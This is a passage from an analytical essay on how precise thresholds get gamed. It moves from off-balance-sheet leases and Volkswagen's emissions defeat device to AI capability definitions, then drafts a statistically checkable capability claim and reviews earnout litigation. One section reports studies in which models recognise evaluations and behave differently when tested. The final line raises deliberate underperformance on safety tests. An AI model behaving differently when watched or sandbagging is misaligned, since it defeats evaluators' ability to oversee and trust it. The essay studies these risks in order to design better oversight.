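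Bengt Holmström, who shared the prize with Hart, and Paul Milgrom described one way this happens. UNSW's *what is contract theory and why it deserved a Nobel Prize* (2016) illustrates their 1991 paper with a teacher who can work on pupils' test scores or on their creativity. If the school can see only the scores and pays for high ones, the teacher may neglect creativity. High scores may have been a fair sign of good teaching before the bonus, but afterwards they may show only that the teacher drilled the class for the test.

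A measure is more likely to stay accurate when used as a target if the easiest way to raise the score is to improve the thing it measures. To score better on secret, unfamiliar puzzle games, a developer may have to build a model that learns unfamiliar games. But a developer that wants more votes from visitors to a website may find it easier to please them than to give better answers.

### Leases just under 90 percent

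For decades, US accounting rules required a company to treat a lease as a purchase, and report the debt on its balance sheet, if the lease met any of four tests. Two of the tests were numerical: the lease lasted at least 75 percent of the asset's useful life, or the present value of the payments was at least 90 percent of the asset's value. If a lease met none of the tests, the company disclosed the future payments only in the notes to its accounts.

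Suppose an airline leases a $100 million aircraft for 18 years of its 25-year life, or 72 percent. At an interest rate of 8 percent, a rent of $9.65 million a year is worth $90.4 million today, so the airline has to report the debt. If it negotiates the rent down to $9.55 million, the payments are worth $89.5 million, and the balance sheet shows no debt for the aircraft.

Many companies arranged their leases this way. In a report to Congress and the president, staff of the SEC (2005) found that lease terms clustered where they "approach, but do not cross" the limits. The staff called lease structuring "an industry unto itself", in which lawyers, banks and accountants helped companies get the accounting they wanted. Extrapolating from 200 companies, they estimated that US companies had about $1.25 trillion of future lease payments off their balance sheets, more than 25 times the amount on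 them. Much of this was probably ordinary renting, so the figure doesn't measure the gaming. But as Goodhart's law would predict, the rule seems to have worked less well once companies designed leases around it. The staff thought critics would have regarded the rule much more highly if companies had still been using the kinds of lease that existed when it was written.

The new rules took effect more than 13 years after the SEC staff's report. The US accounting standards board (FASB, 2016) and its international counterpart (IASB, 2016) issued new standards in early 2016, which most large companies had to follow from 2019. IASB estimated that listed companies had $3.3 trillion of lease commitments, over 85 percent of them off their balance sheets.

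Companies now have to put nearly all leases on the balance sheet. Leases of 12 months or less are still exempt, but companies gain much less by staying under this cut-off. An airline could keep at most a year's rent off its balance sheet, and it might lose the aircraft when the year ended. The same idea could help with capability thresholds. If each increase in a model's ability required a few more safeguards, a developer would gain less by staying just below any one threshold than it does when a single threshold triggers all the safeguards.

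### Volkswagen's test mode

The lease structures were generally legal, and companies disclosed the payments in their notes, whereas Volkswagen's gaming was secret and criminal. According to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, the company's engineers found they could not build a diesel engine that both met new US limits on nitrogen oxides and attracted enough customers, so they wrote software that recognised the official emissions test.

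The test was easy to recognise because it followed a published driving pattern, with the car on rollers in a laboratory. According to regulators quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software tracked the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had run and the air pressure. If these matched the test, the car kept its emissions low enough to pass. On the road, it reduced its emissions controls and emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

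Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy in March 2014 by measuring emissions on the road, and the company misled regulators for about 18 more months. In January 2017, it agreed to pay $4.3 billion in penalties. Fortune (2017) put Volkswagen's total US spending, including settlements with owners, dealers and others, at up to $25 billion.

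US law already backed up the precise test with a broad standard, a ban on "defeat devices". eCFR's *Definitions*, in the rules for heavy vehicles, describes these as devices that make emissions controls less effective in conditions drivers can expect in normal use, with some exceptions. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibition of defeat devices* (2013), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could test a car in any such conditions. A manufacturer under investigation had to satisfy the agency that its design did not weaken the controls unnecessarily.

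This ban let the authorities punish Volkswagen even though its cars had passed the test. But it didn't stop the company from selling them for years, because a broad standard has little effect until somebody checks. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the agency announced a week after it first accused Volkswagen that it would add screening for defeat devices to its oversight programmes.

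### Gaming a capability definition

A developer that wants a model to end up on the convenient side of a definition has five main ways to arrange it.

- It can choose the variant, as Meta did when it advertised the rating of a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it didn't release.
- It can test too weakly. Anthropic admitted that some of its early tests lacked basic elicitation.
- It can avoid testing. OpenAI had no robust test for long-range autonomy when it released GPT-5.3-Codex.
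- It can reinterpret the words, as OpenAI did when it read "in conjunction with" in the way that required less of it.
- It can revise the threshold as its models get near. Anthropic replaced its test of entry-level research ability when its models were approaching it.

These examples don't prove that anyone meant to game a definition. Staff may run a weak test because they are short of time, and a company may change a threshold because the old one was badly written. Outsiders can see whom a company's decisions favour, though they can't see its motives. If a developer ignored its own interests when settling doubtful points, and each was equally likely to go either way, five in a row would favour it only about 3 percent of the time.

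Outsiders need a record of such decisions to count them. Stelling and colleagues found that companies had weakened some commitments in revised frameworks without clear justification. They write that observers can't easily tell weakening from legitimate adaptation without a log of changes and the reasons for them. They also found that several developers measure their risks relative to their competitors', so these developers could all lower their precautions together without rewriting a threshold.

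A model might also behave differently when tested, as Volkswagen's cars did, without an engineer programming it to. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models records of conversations and coding sessions, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Given one record of each kind, the weakest models would pick out the test about 76 percent of the time and the best about 89 percent, compared with 50 percent by chance. Newer models did better than older ones from the same company. Li and colleagues also cite Anthropic's 2025 finding that one model's remarks about being tested rose from 20 to 80 percent during training. In other experiments they cite, researchers changed how safely models behaved by altering the internal signals linked to recognising a test.

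Because Li and colleagues asked the models directly, their results don't show how often a model suspects a test unprompted, or what it then does. But they make it riskier to assume a model will behave in use as it did in a test. The definition of a defeat device is a useful precedent because it doesn't mention intention. A similar rule for AI could depend on whether a model performs differently in tests and in use, so nobody would have to prove why.

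### Remedies and their costs

Lawmakers or developers could copy the emissions rules and back a precise test with a broad standard. For example, a framework could count a model as dangerous if it scores 60 percent on a named hacking test, or if other good evidence shows that it has the ability the test is meant to detect. A developer would then gain less from testing weakly or choosing a convenient variant. But the second condition would bring back the judgement that the number was supposed to replace, and honest developers would find it harder to know whether their models counted as dangerous. A company that trains a smaller model to stay below a computing limit might be evading the rule or doing what its drafters wanted. A fair standard would depend on whether the smaller model has the dangerous ability, whatever the company's reason for making it small.

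Outside testers could also run the tests, as the West Virginia researchers did when they chose their own road conditions. They could keep the questions secret, decide when to test and use the version that customers get. Because a model may still recognise the test, they would also need to check samples of real work. If the model passed 10 of 50 tasks in a test but 30 of 50 similar tasks for customers, chance would be very unlikely to explain the gap, although the customers' tasks might have been easier. This would cost money and reduce customers' privacy, since records of real use contain their secrets. Testers who depend on a developer for access may also hesitate to publish results that embarrass it.

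The easiest remedy is to apply a threshold change only to models whose training begins after the developer publishes the change. OpenAI's clarification would then not have covered GPT-5.3-Codex, and the entry-level test would still have applied to any Anthropic model already in training in February 2026. Developers would sometimes have to keep using a test they knew was faulty, so changes that make a threshold stricter should be exempt. Developers could also rewrite a threshold just before training began, or call a small update a new model. Requiring a few months' notice would make last-minute rewrites harder, but somebody would still have to decide what counts as a new model.

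None of this settles what a disputed phrase means, so whoever decides should have no stake in the answer. Few companies have even internal checks. When Stelling and colleagues scored 12 safety frameworks, seven companies got zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated risk executive was also zero. Even an internal auditor may not be independent, as Shell's was not.

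A regulator could choose outside reviewers, pay them the same whatever they concluded, and bill the developer. Independent reviewers would be hard to find, because many people who understand the most advanced models work for a developer, have worked for one or hope to. Reviewers with no stake in the outcome also lose nothing if they delay a harmless product or approve a dangerous one, so they should at least have to publish their reasons.

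### The case for leaving some thresholds vague

A developer that knows the exact threshold can aim just below it. Suppose a model needs strict safeguards if it scores 60 percent or more on a test. The developer then has a reason to aim for 59 percent and release the model without them. If an independent panel might instead set the threshold anywhere between 50 and 70 percent, a cautious developer will add the safeguards at 50. A vague threshold can therefore make developers more careful than a precise one. This works only if someone else sets the threshold, because a developer that sets its own can choose 70.

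Vague wording can also cover dangers that nobody foresaw, as the word "including" does in OpenAI's definition of High. Precise wording may be impossible to apply, like the sixfold buffer in Anthropic's first policy. Stelling and colleagues, who criticise discretionary language, accept that it may be pragmatic given the technical uncertainty. They suggest current frameworks may work better for helping companies improve their own risk management than for helping outsiders hold them to account. If critics treat every abandoned number as a broken promise, companies may stop publishing numbers they are unsure about.

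These arguments are strongest for abilities that are still distant and hard to measure, such as AGI. They are weaker for hacking, which developers already test for in new models. They also justify vagueness only about the ability itself. Even if OpenAI and Microsoft couldn't agree on what AGI was, they could have published the names of their AGI panel's members, a deadline for its verdict and a requirement that it explain its decision.

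Some precise thresholds can also be kept secret until the test is over. An outside evaluator could deposit a pass mark with a regulator beforehand and publish it afterwards. The developer couldn't aim just below the mark, and the evaluator couldn't change it after seeing the result.

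## Writing a capability claim that can be checked: a worked example

A developer could use existing methods to write a capability claim that people can hold it to. Suppose it starts with "our model can do the work of a junior software engineer". If the model fails half of a customer's tasks, the customer still can't show that the claim is false, because the developer can reply that it meant easier tasks, better tools or a weaker engineer. The table gives a first draft of a checkable version. Model X, its developer and all the figures are hypothetical.

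| Part | First draft | Reason | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Model X 4.1, in the release customers can buy | Customers don't get laboratory versions | The whole Model X family, including updates nobody has tested |
| Task set and holder | 200 unpublished tasks that employers recently gave junior engineers, held by an outside evaluator | The developer can't train on them | A public benchmark, which anyone can rerun but models may have memorized |
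| Human comparison | Engineers with 6 to 24 months of paid experience, with one working day per task | Gives "junior" a meaning | Job titles, which differ between employers |
| Pass mark | More than 50 percent, the engineers' own score | Ties the number to what engineers do | A round number such as 80 percent |
| Elicitation | One attempt, ordinary tools, at most $300 of computing per task | Resembles normal use, at about a day's pay | The best of many attempts, which suits tests for dangerous abilities |
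| Effective date | 1 March 2027 | Models and tools change | "Currently", which has no fixed meaning |
| Decider | The evaluator, for a fixed fee | It earns the same whatever it finds | The developer, which knows the model best but profits from a pass |
| Deadline for a ruling | 30 days after the test begins | A newer model may soon replace this one | No deadline, so the developer can keep advertising in the meantime |
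| Duty to correct | Within five business days, wherever the developer made the claim | People who saw the advertisement may never read a later report | A note in the next report |
| Consequence | Three months' fees back for customers who ask | The money goes to the people the claim misled | A fine, which needs a regulator |

The tasks would include vague requests as well as clear ones. The maintainers of each piece of software would accept or reject the results without knowing whether a person or the model produced them. A public body could hold the tasks instead. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a US government programme, announced in July 2026, that tests models on data their developers can't see.

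The claim also has to cover more than the 200 tasks, because customers will bring their own. According to ExecutiveGov's summary, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across a broader population of similar questions. The second is more useful to customers but also more uncertain.

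### How many tasks the test needs

A model that completes 110 of the 200 tasks, or 55 percent, may have passed only by luck. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting a margin of error with every score. The 95 percent confidence interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Here the standard error is √(0.55 × 0.45 / 200), or 3.5 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 48 to 62 percent. A model that would complete only 49 percent of such tasks in the long run could score 55 percent on this test.

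The draft therefore needs a stricter rule, under which the model passes only if the whole interval lies above 50 percent. A model whose true rate is exactly 50 percent would then pass by luck about one time in 40.

If a model scores 55 percent, the test needs at least 381 tasks for the 95 percent confidence interval to lie entirely above 50 percent (1.96² × 0.55 × 0.45 / 0.05², rounded up). But with exactly 381 tasks, a model whose true rate is 55 percent would score below 55 percent, and so fail, about half the time. To give that model an 80 percent chance of passing, the evaluator needs about 780 tasks.

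Even 780 is too few if some of the tasks resemble each other. Miller calculated standard errors for a reading test with many questions about each passage, and found that the correct figure was three times the naive one. Coding tasks from the same codebase have the same problem. If the evaluator takes four tasks from each of 250 codebases, and results within a codebase have a correlation of 0.1, the variance is 1.3 times what it would be for unrelated tasks (1 + 3 × 0.1). The 1,000 tasks give about as much precision as 770 unrelated ones, and the model has to complete 536 of the 1,000 to pass.

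Repeating tasks takes less work than finding new ones. In Miller's example, where the model's chances of success on the tasks are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, averaging four runs of each task halves the variance of the overall score, so 200 tasks run four times are about as informative as 400 run once. But repetition can never reduce that variance by more than two thirds.

Very small tests need a different formula for the confidence interval. After ten successes in ten tasks, the usual formula gives an interval from 100 to 100 percent, which wrongly implies no uncertainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) finds that the Wilson interval stays reliable in small samples. For ten out of ten, it runs from 72 to 100 percent.

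The fixed mark of 50 percent does not account for chance in the engineers' own score. The evaluator could instead test whether the model is worse than the engineers by no more than an agreed margin, which statisticians call a non-inferiority test. If the engineers score 50 percent on 200 tasks and the model scores 55 percent, the interval for the difference runs from 4.8 points worse to 14.8 points better, assuming the two sets of results are independent. The model passes with a margin of 5 points and fails with a margin of 4, so whoever chooses the margin may decide the result. A fixed mark is easier to explain and harder to argue about, but the evaluator should publish the engineers' margin of error beside it.

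### Three attempts to game the draft

A developer could quietly repeat a test until it passed by luck. If the true rate is 50 percent, ten independent tests give it a 22 percent chance of passing at least once. To prevent this, the developer should have to enter the claim, the model version, the tools and the pass mark in a public, dated register before the test, and the evaluator should have to publish the result whatever it is. *Evaluation Cards* recommends a similar registration before anyone builds an evaluation. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) says researchers should also disclose how many prompts they tried and which models they tested beforehand, since they may have kept a prompt only because it gave the result they expected.

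For *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), the researchers locked the pass criteria, the exact prompts and the grading scripts before collecting any data. Their software checked the model's identifier after every response and stopped if it had changed.

A developer can go further and register the claim before the model exists. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose this for studies in which language models label data. They tested 11 setups on 20 models, using questions where they knew there was no real effect. About 73 percent of the time, a setup that produced a false effect with one model did not produce one with the next model released. Labelling food diaries is very different from writing software, so the figure is only a rough guide, but it suggests that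 early registration would stop many attempts to manipulate results, though not all.

Another developer might wait for the results and then dispute the tasks. Suppose its model completes 500 of 1,000 tasks and fails. If the developer persuades the evaluator that 70 of the failed tasks were faulty, the score becomes 500 out of 930, or 53.8 percent, and the model passes. Some tasks will be faulty, so the evaluator should look for them before anyone attempts the test. If it finds a faulty task later, it should remove that task from both the model's and the engineers' results. It should also count a run that breaks off as a failure.

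A developer could also pass honestly, then replace the model with a cheaper version and keep the advertisement. The claim should end when the release changes, unless the developer shows that the new version is less than 5 points worse. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, because a small test will rarely find one. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) gives an example that amounts to a new model 20 points worse than the old one, a tolerance of 5 points and a standard error of 10. A rule that blocks the new model only when the test proves harm would release it 56 percent of the time, compared with less than 0.1 percent for a rule that requires proof that the loss is within the tolerance.

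This proof takes a manageable number of tasks if both versions attempt the same ones, because differences in difficulty then largely cancel out. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two versions' results, about 785 unrelated tasks give an equally good new version an 80 percent chance of passing.

### The repaired clause

1. On 1 March 2027, Model X 4.1, in the release customers can buy, completes more than 50 percent of software tasks of the kind in Schedule A. Engineers with 6 to 24 months of paid experience completed 50 percent of the test tasks, with one working day for each.
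2. The evaluator draws 1,000 unpublished tasks from 250 codebases and removes faulty ones before anyone attempts them. The model gets one attempt at each, with the tools in Schedule B and at most $300 of computing. An unfinished run is a failure.
3. The model passes if the whole 95 percent interval, adjusted for tasks from the same codebase, lies above 50 percent. It falls short if the whole interval lies below 50 percent. Any other result is "not settled".
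4. Before the evaluator draws the tasks, the developer publicly registers this clause, the model's identifier and all earlier tests of the same kind. The evaluator tests each version once and publishes the result within 30 days of starting.
5. The claim ends when the developer changes the release, unless a test on shared tasks shows that the new version is less than 5 points worse.
6. A developer that learns the claim was wrong corrects it within five business days wherever it made it, and returns three months' fees to any customer who asks.

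A developer may want a second try after an unlucky result. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) advises testers to adjust for repeated looks at the data. Here the evaluator could allow two tests and use a 97.5 percent interval in both, which raises the number of tasks the model must complete from 536 to 541.

### Claims that a model lacks the ability

A safety framework might require safeguards once a model can do a junior engineer's work. The developer then benefits from a low score, so the test has to be reversed, and the upper limit of the interval has to be below 50 percent to show that the model lacks the ability. A score of 45 percent on 200 tasks isn't low enough, because its interval reaches 52 percent. The same result can therefore lead to different decisions in different documents.

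| Tasks completed out of 1,000 | Contract payment | Safety framework | Public statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 536 or more | Due | Safeguards required | The model passed |
| 465 to 535 | Not due | Safeguards required until a further test settles the matter | The test did not settle whether the model has the ability |
| 464 or fewer | Not due | No safeguards required on this ground | The model fell short under these conditions |

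The contract requires the party that wants the money to prove the ability, while the safety framework requires the developer to prove its absence, because a missing safeguard can do more harm than an unnecessary one. A finding of "not ruled out" should also expire. The developer could have 90 days to arrange a larger test, with the safeguards in place meanwhile, and would have to publish the reason for any extension. Without a deadline, the developer could repeat the phrase for years, as OpenAI could with "treated as High".

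The framework should also have the evaluator choose the tools, allow many attempts and use a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. One attempt with ordinary tools shows what a typical customer gets, but a determined user may try a hundred times. The engineers' score may also be the wrong threshold, since a model that completes only 10 percent of the tasks could still do serious damage.

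*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that tests for dangerous abilities have at least a 95 percent chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter. If that effect were a true rate of 55 percent against a threshold of 50 percent, the evaluator would need almost 1,300 unrelated tasks instead of 780.

Some harms are too rare for any practical test to detect reliably. If a model does nothing harmful in 1,000 independent trials, its true rate of harm could still be 0.3 percent, or 3,000 cases in a million uses. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) shows that for any limit on the number of trials, there is a rate of harm below which a clean result is not informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts. For harms this rare, a developer has to rely on monitoring as well as testing.

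### Expert or arbitrator

A contract has to specify how much the evaluator may decide. In an expert determination, the parties ask a specialist to settle a particular question, usually one of fact, and agree to accept the answer. An arbitrator is more like a private judge, and hears both sides, rules on the law and can award damages. *Terrell v. Kiromic Biopharma, Inc* (Traynor, 2023), a Delaware Supreme Court ruling, distinguishes the two by the authority the parties delegate.

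For Model X, an evaluator acting as an expert would count the completed tasks and calculate the interval. A court would decide whether the developer had hidden earlier tests and, if so, what it owed. Arbitration would let one decision-maker settle everything in private, but Weinstein, Richter and colleagues note in *Delaware Supreme Court Guidance on ADR Provisions to Resolve Earnout Disputes* that it usually takes longer and costs more.

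Two Delaware cases from 2026 show how easily companies can leave a decider's role unclear. Both involved an earnout, an extra payment that the buyer of a business owes if the business later meets a target. In February the state's Supreme Court let an accounting firm decide whether a buyer had acted in bad faith, although the contract mentioned only the "calculation" of the earnout. The sellers' representative had earlier insisted that the process was arbitration, and the court held the representative to that position. In August a lower court sent similar accusations to a judge and left the accountant only the measurement, even though the contract called the accountant's decision an "arbitration award". The law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) advises parties to state the decider's role, which terms the decider may interpret and what remedies it can grant.

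The Model X contract would therefore add that the evaluator "acts as an expert and not as an arbitrator" and may decide whether a task fits Schedule A, but not whether anyone broke the contract.

Whoever decides whether the claim was met should also be independent of the developer. In the Kiromic case, a drug company's contract let a committee of its own board interpret a former director's stock options. The committee cancelled options on about a million shares and gave no reasons. The Supreme Court accepted that the committee could decide first, but ordered the lower court to review the committee's legal conclusions. A developer that let its own safety committee decide could expect a similar dispute.

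### When the party in control would rather miss

The Model X clause assumes that the developer wants to pass. Sometimes the party that controls the work saves money if the work fails, as in the dispute over Auris Health, a maker of surgical robots.

Johnson & Johnson (J&J) bought Auris in 2019 for $3.4 billion in cash and up to $2.35 billion more if the robots met ten milestones. The largest regulatory milestone, worth $400 million, required Auris's iPlatform robot to get "510(k)" clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for two kinds of abdominal surgery by the end of 2021. 510(k) clearance is for devices that closely resemble ones already on the market.

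After the sale, J&J controlled the engineers, the budget and the applications to the FDA. The contract therefore required J&J to make the same effort as it usually made for its own "priority" devices, and prohibited it from acting with the intention of avoiding a payment.

*Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* (LeGrow, 2026), the Delaware Supreme Court's ruling, recounts that within days J&J made iPlatform compete with J&J's own robot, Verb. The competition took more than 80 Auris staff away from their planned work. iPlatform won, but J&J merged the two projects, although it expected this to delay the launch by a year. When the chief executive asked why the combined project was worth less, the finance chief answered that it looked better after accounting for what would happen to the milestone payments. In 2020 J&J wrote the value of the milestones down to zero and recorded a gain of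 about $984 million. It never submitted iPlatform for approval and paid none of the $2.35 billion.

The trial court awarded the sellers just over $1 billion in 2024. On 12 January 2026 the Supreme Court upheld most of the decision, including a finding that J&J had committed fraud over a milestone for another robot. J&J had called that milestone highly certain without mentioning that a patient had died in a related study.

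The sellers lost on the $400 million milestone because the contract named only one FDA route, 510(k). After the sale, the FDA decided that new surgical robots like iPlatform had to use another route, De Novo. De Novo already existed when the companies signed, and the court refused to add an alternative that they could have written in themselves. The trial court had valued the milestone at $300 million, based on an estimated 75 percent chance of approval, so the omission cost the sellers that amount in damages. Selendy Gay (2026), the law firm that represented them, reports a final judgment of about $811 million, entered on 26 January.

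Precise wording therefore helped the sellers in one place and hurt them in another. Because the contract said "priority", the court could compare J&J's conduct with its treatment of Velys, another J&J robot that had been a priority. "510(k)" tied the payment to a procedure that the FDA could change. Holmes, Halper and colleagues (2026), in *Delaware Supreme Court’s Earnout Decision Reinforces Primacy of Contract*, advise companies to define milestones to include successor routes.

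If a larger company bought Model X's developer and owed the founders money for a pass, the contract would need four more terms:

- The buyer gives Model X at least the share of staff and computing that it gives a named project of its own.
- It doesn't take the payment into account in its decisions about the model.
- The founders can order the test themselves, on the best version that exists, whether or not the buyer has released it.
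- If the evaluator closes or the tasks leak, a named substitute chooses a comparable set.

The parties could also record their estimate of the chance of passing, which would give a court a basis for damages if the buyer blocked the test.

### The public version

A public disclosure can be much shorter, because readers can find the full conditions in the register. It might read: "On 1 March 2027, Model X 4.1 completed 561 of 1,000 unpublished coding tasks (95 percent interval 53 to 60 percent). Engineers with 6 to 24 months' experience completed 500." The developer would add the evaluator's name and fee, and a named person at the evaluator would sign the result, as a qualified person does for a mining disclosure.

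This wording leaves out "can do the work of a junior software engineer", which the test doesn't establish. If the marketing department wants to restore the phrase, it should appear next to the numbers, and the developer should be ready to defend it as a summary of them. A forecast about Model X 5 would need a separate entry in the register, with its own deadline.

### What remains open to abuse

A junior engineer also learns the codebase over months, asks colleagues for help and notices problems that nobody assigned. A developer whose model passes a test of one-day tasks can let customers assume the model does all of this too. Longer tasks would help, but 1,000 tasks that each took an engineer a month would cost about 83 years of wages.

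The evaluator could recruit weak engineers, or pay them so little that they don't try. If good engineers would have completed 60 percent of the tasks, a mark of 50 percent is too low. Paying the engineers a bonus for each accepted task would reduce this problem, and so would publishing how the evaluator chose them. But even an evaluator on a fixed fee has an incentive to favor the developer, because it hopes the developer will hire it again.

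A developer can also register a slightly different version every month. If each version has a true rate of 50 percent and faces a new set of tasks, the chance that at least one of twelve passes is about 26 percent. The register would also show the failed versions, but customers would have to check it to see them.

The confidence interval measures only random variation in the score, so it also can't show whether a model performed badly on purpose in a safety test.
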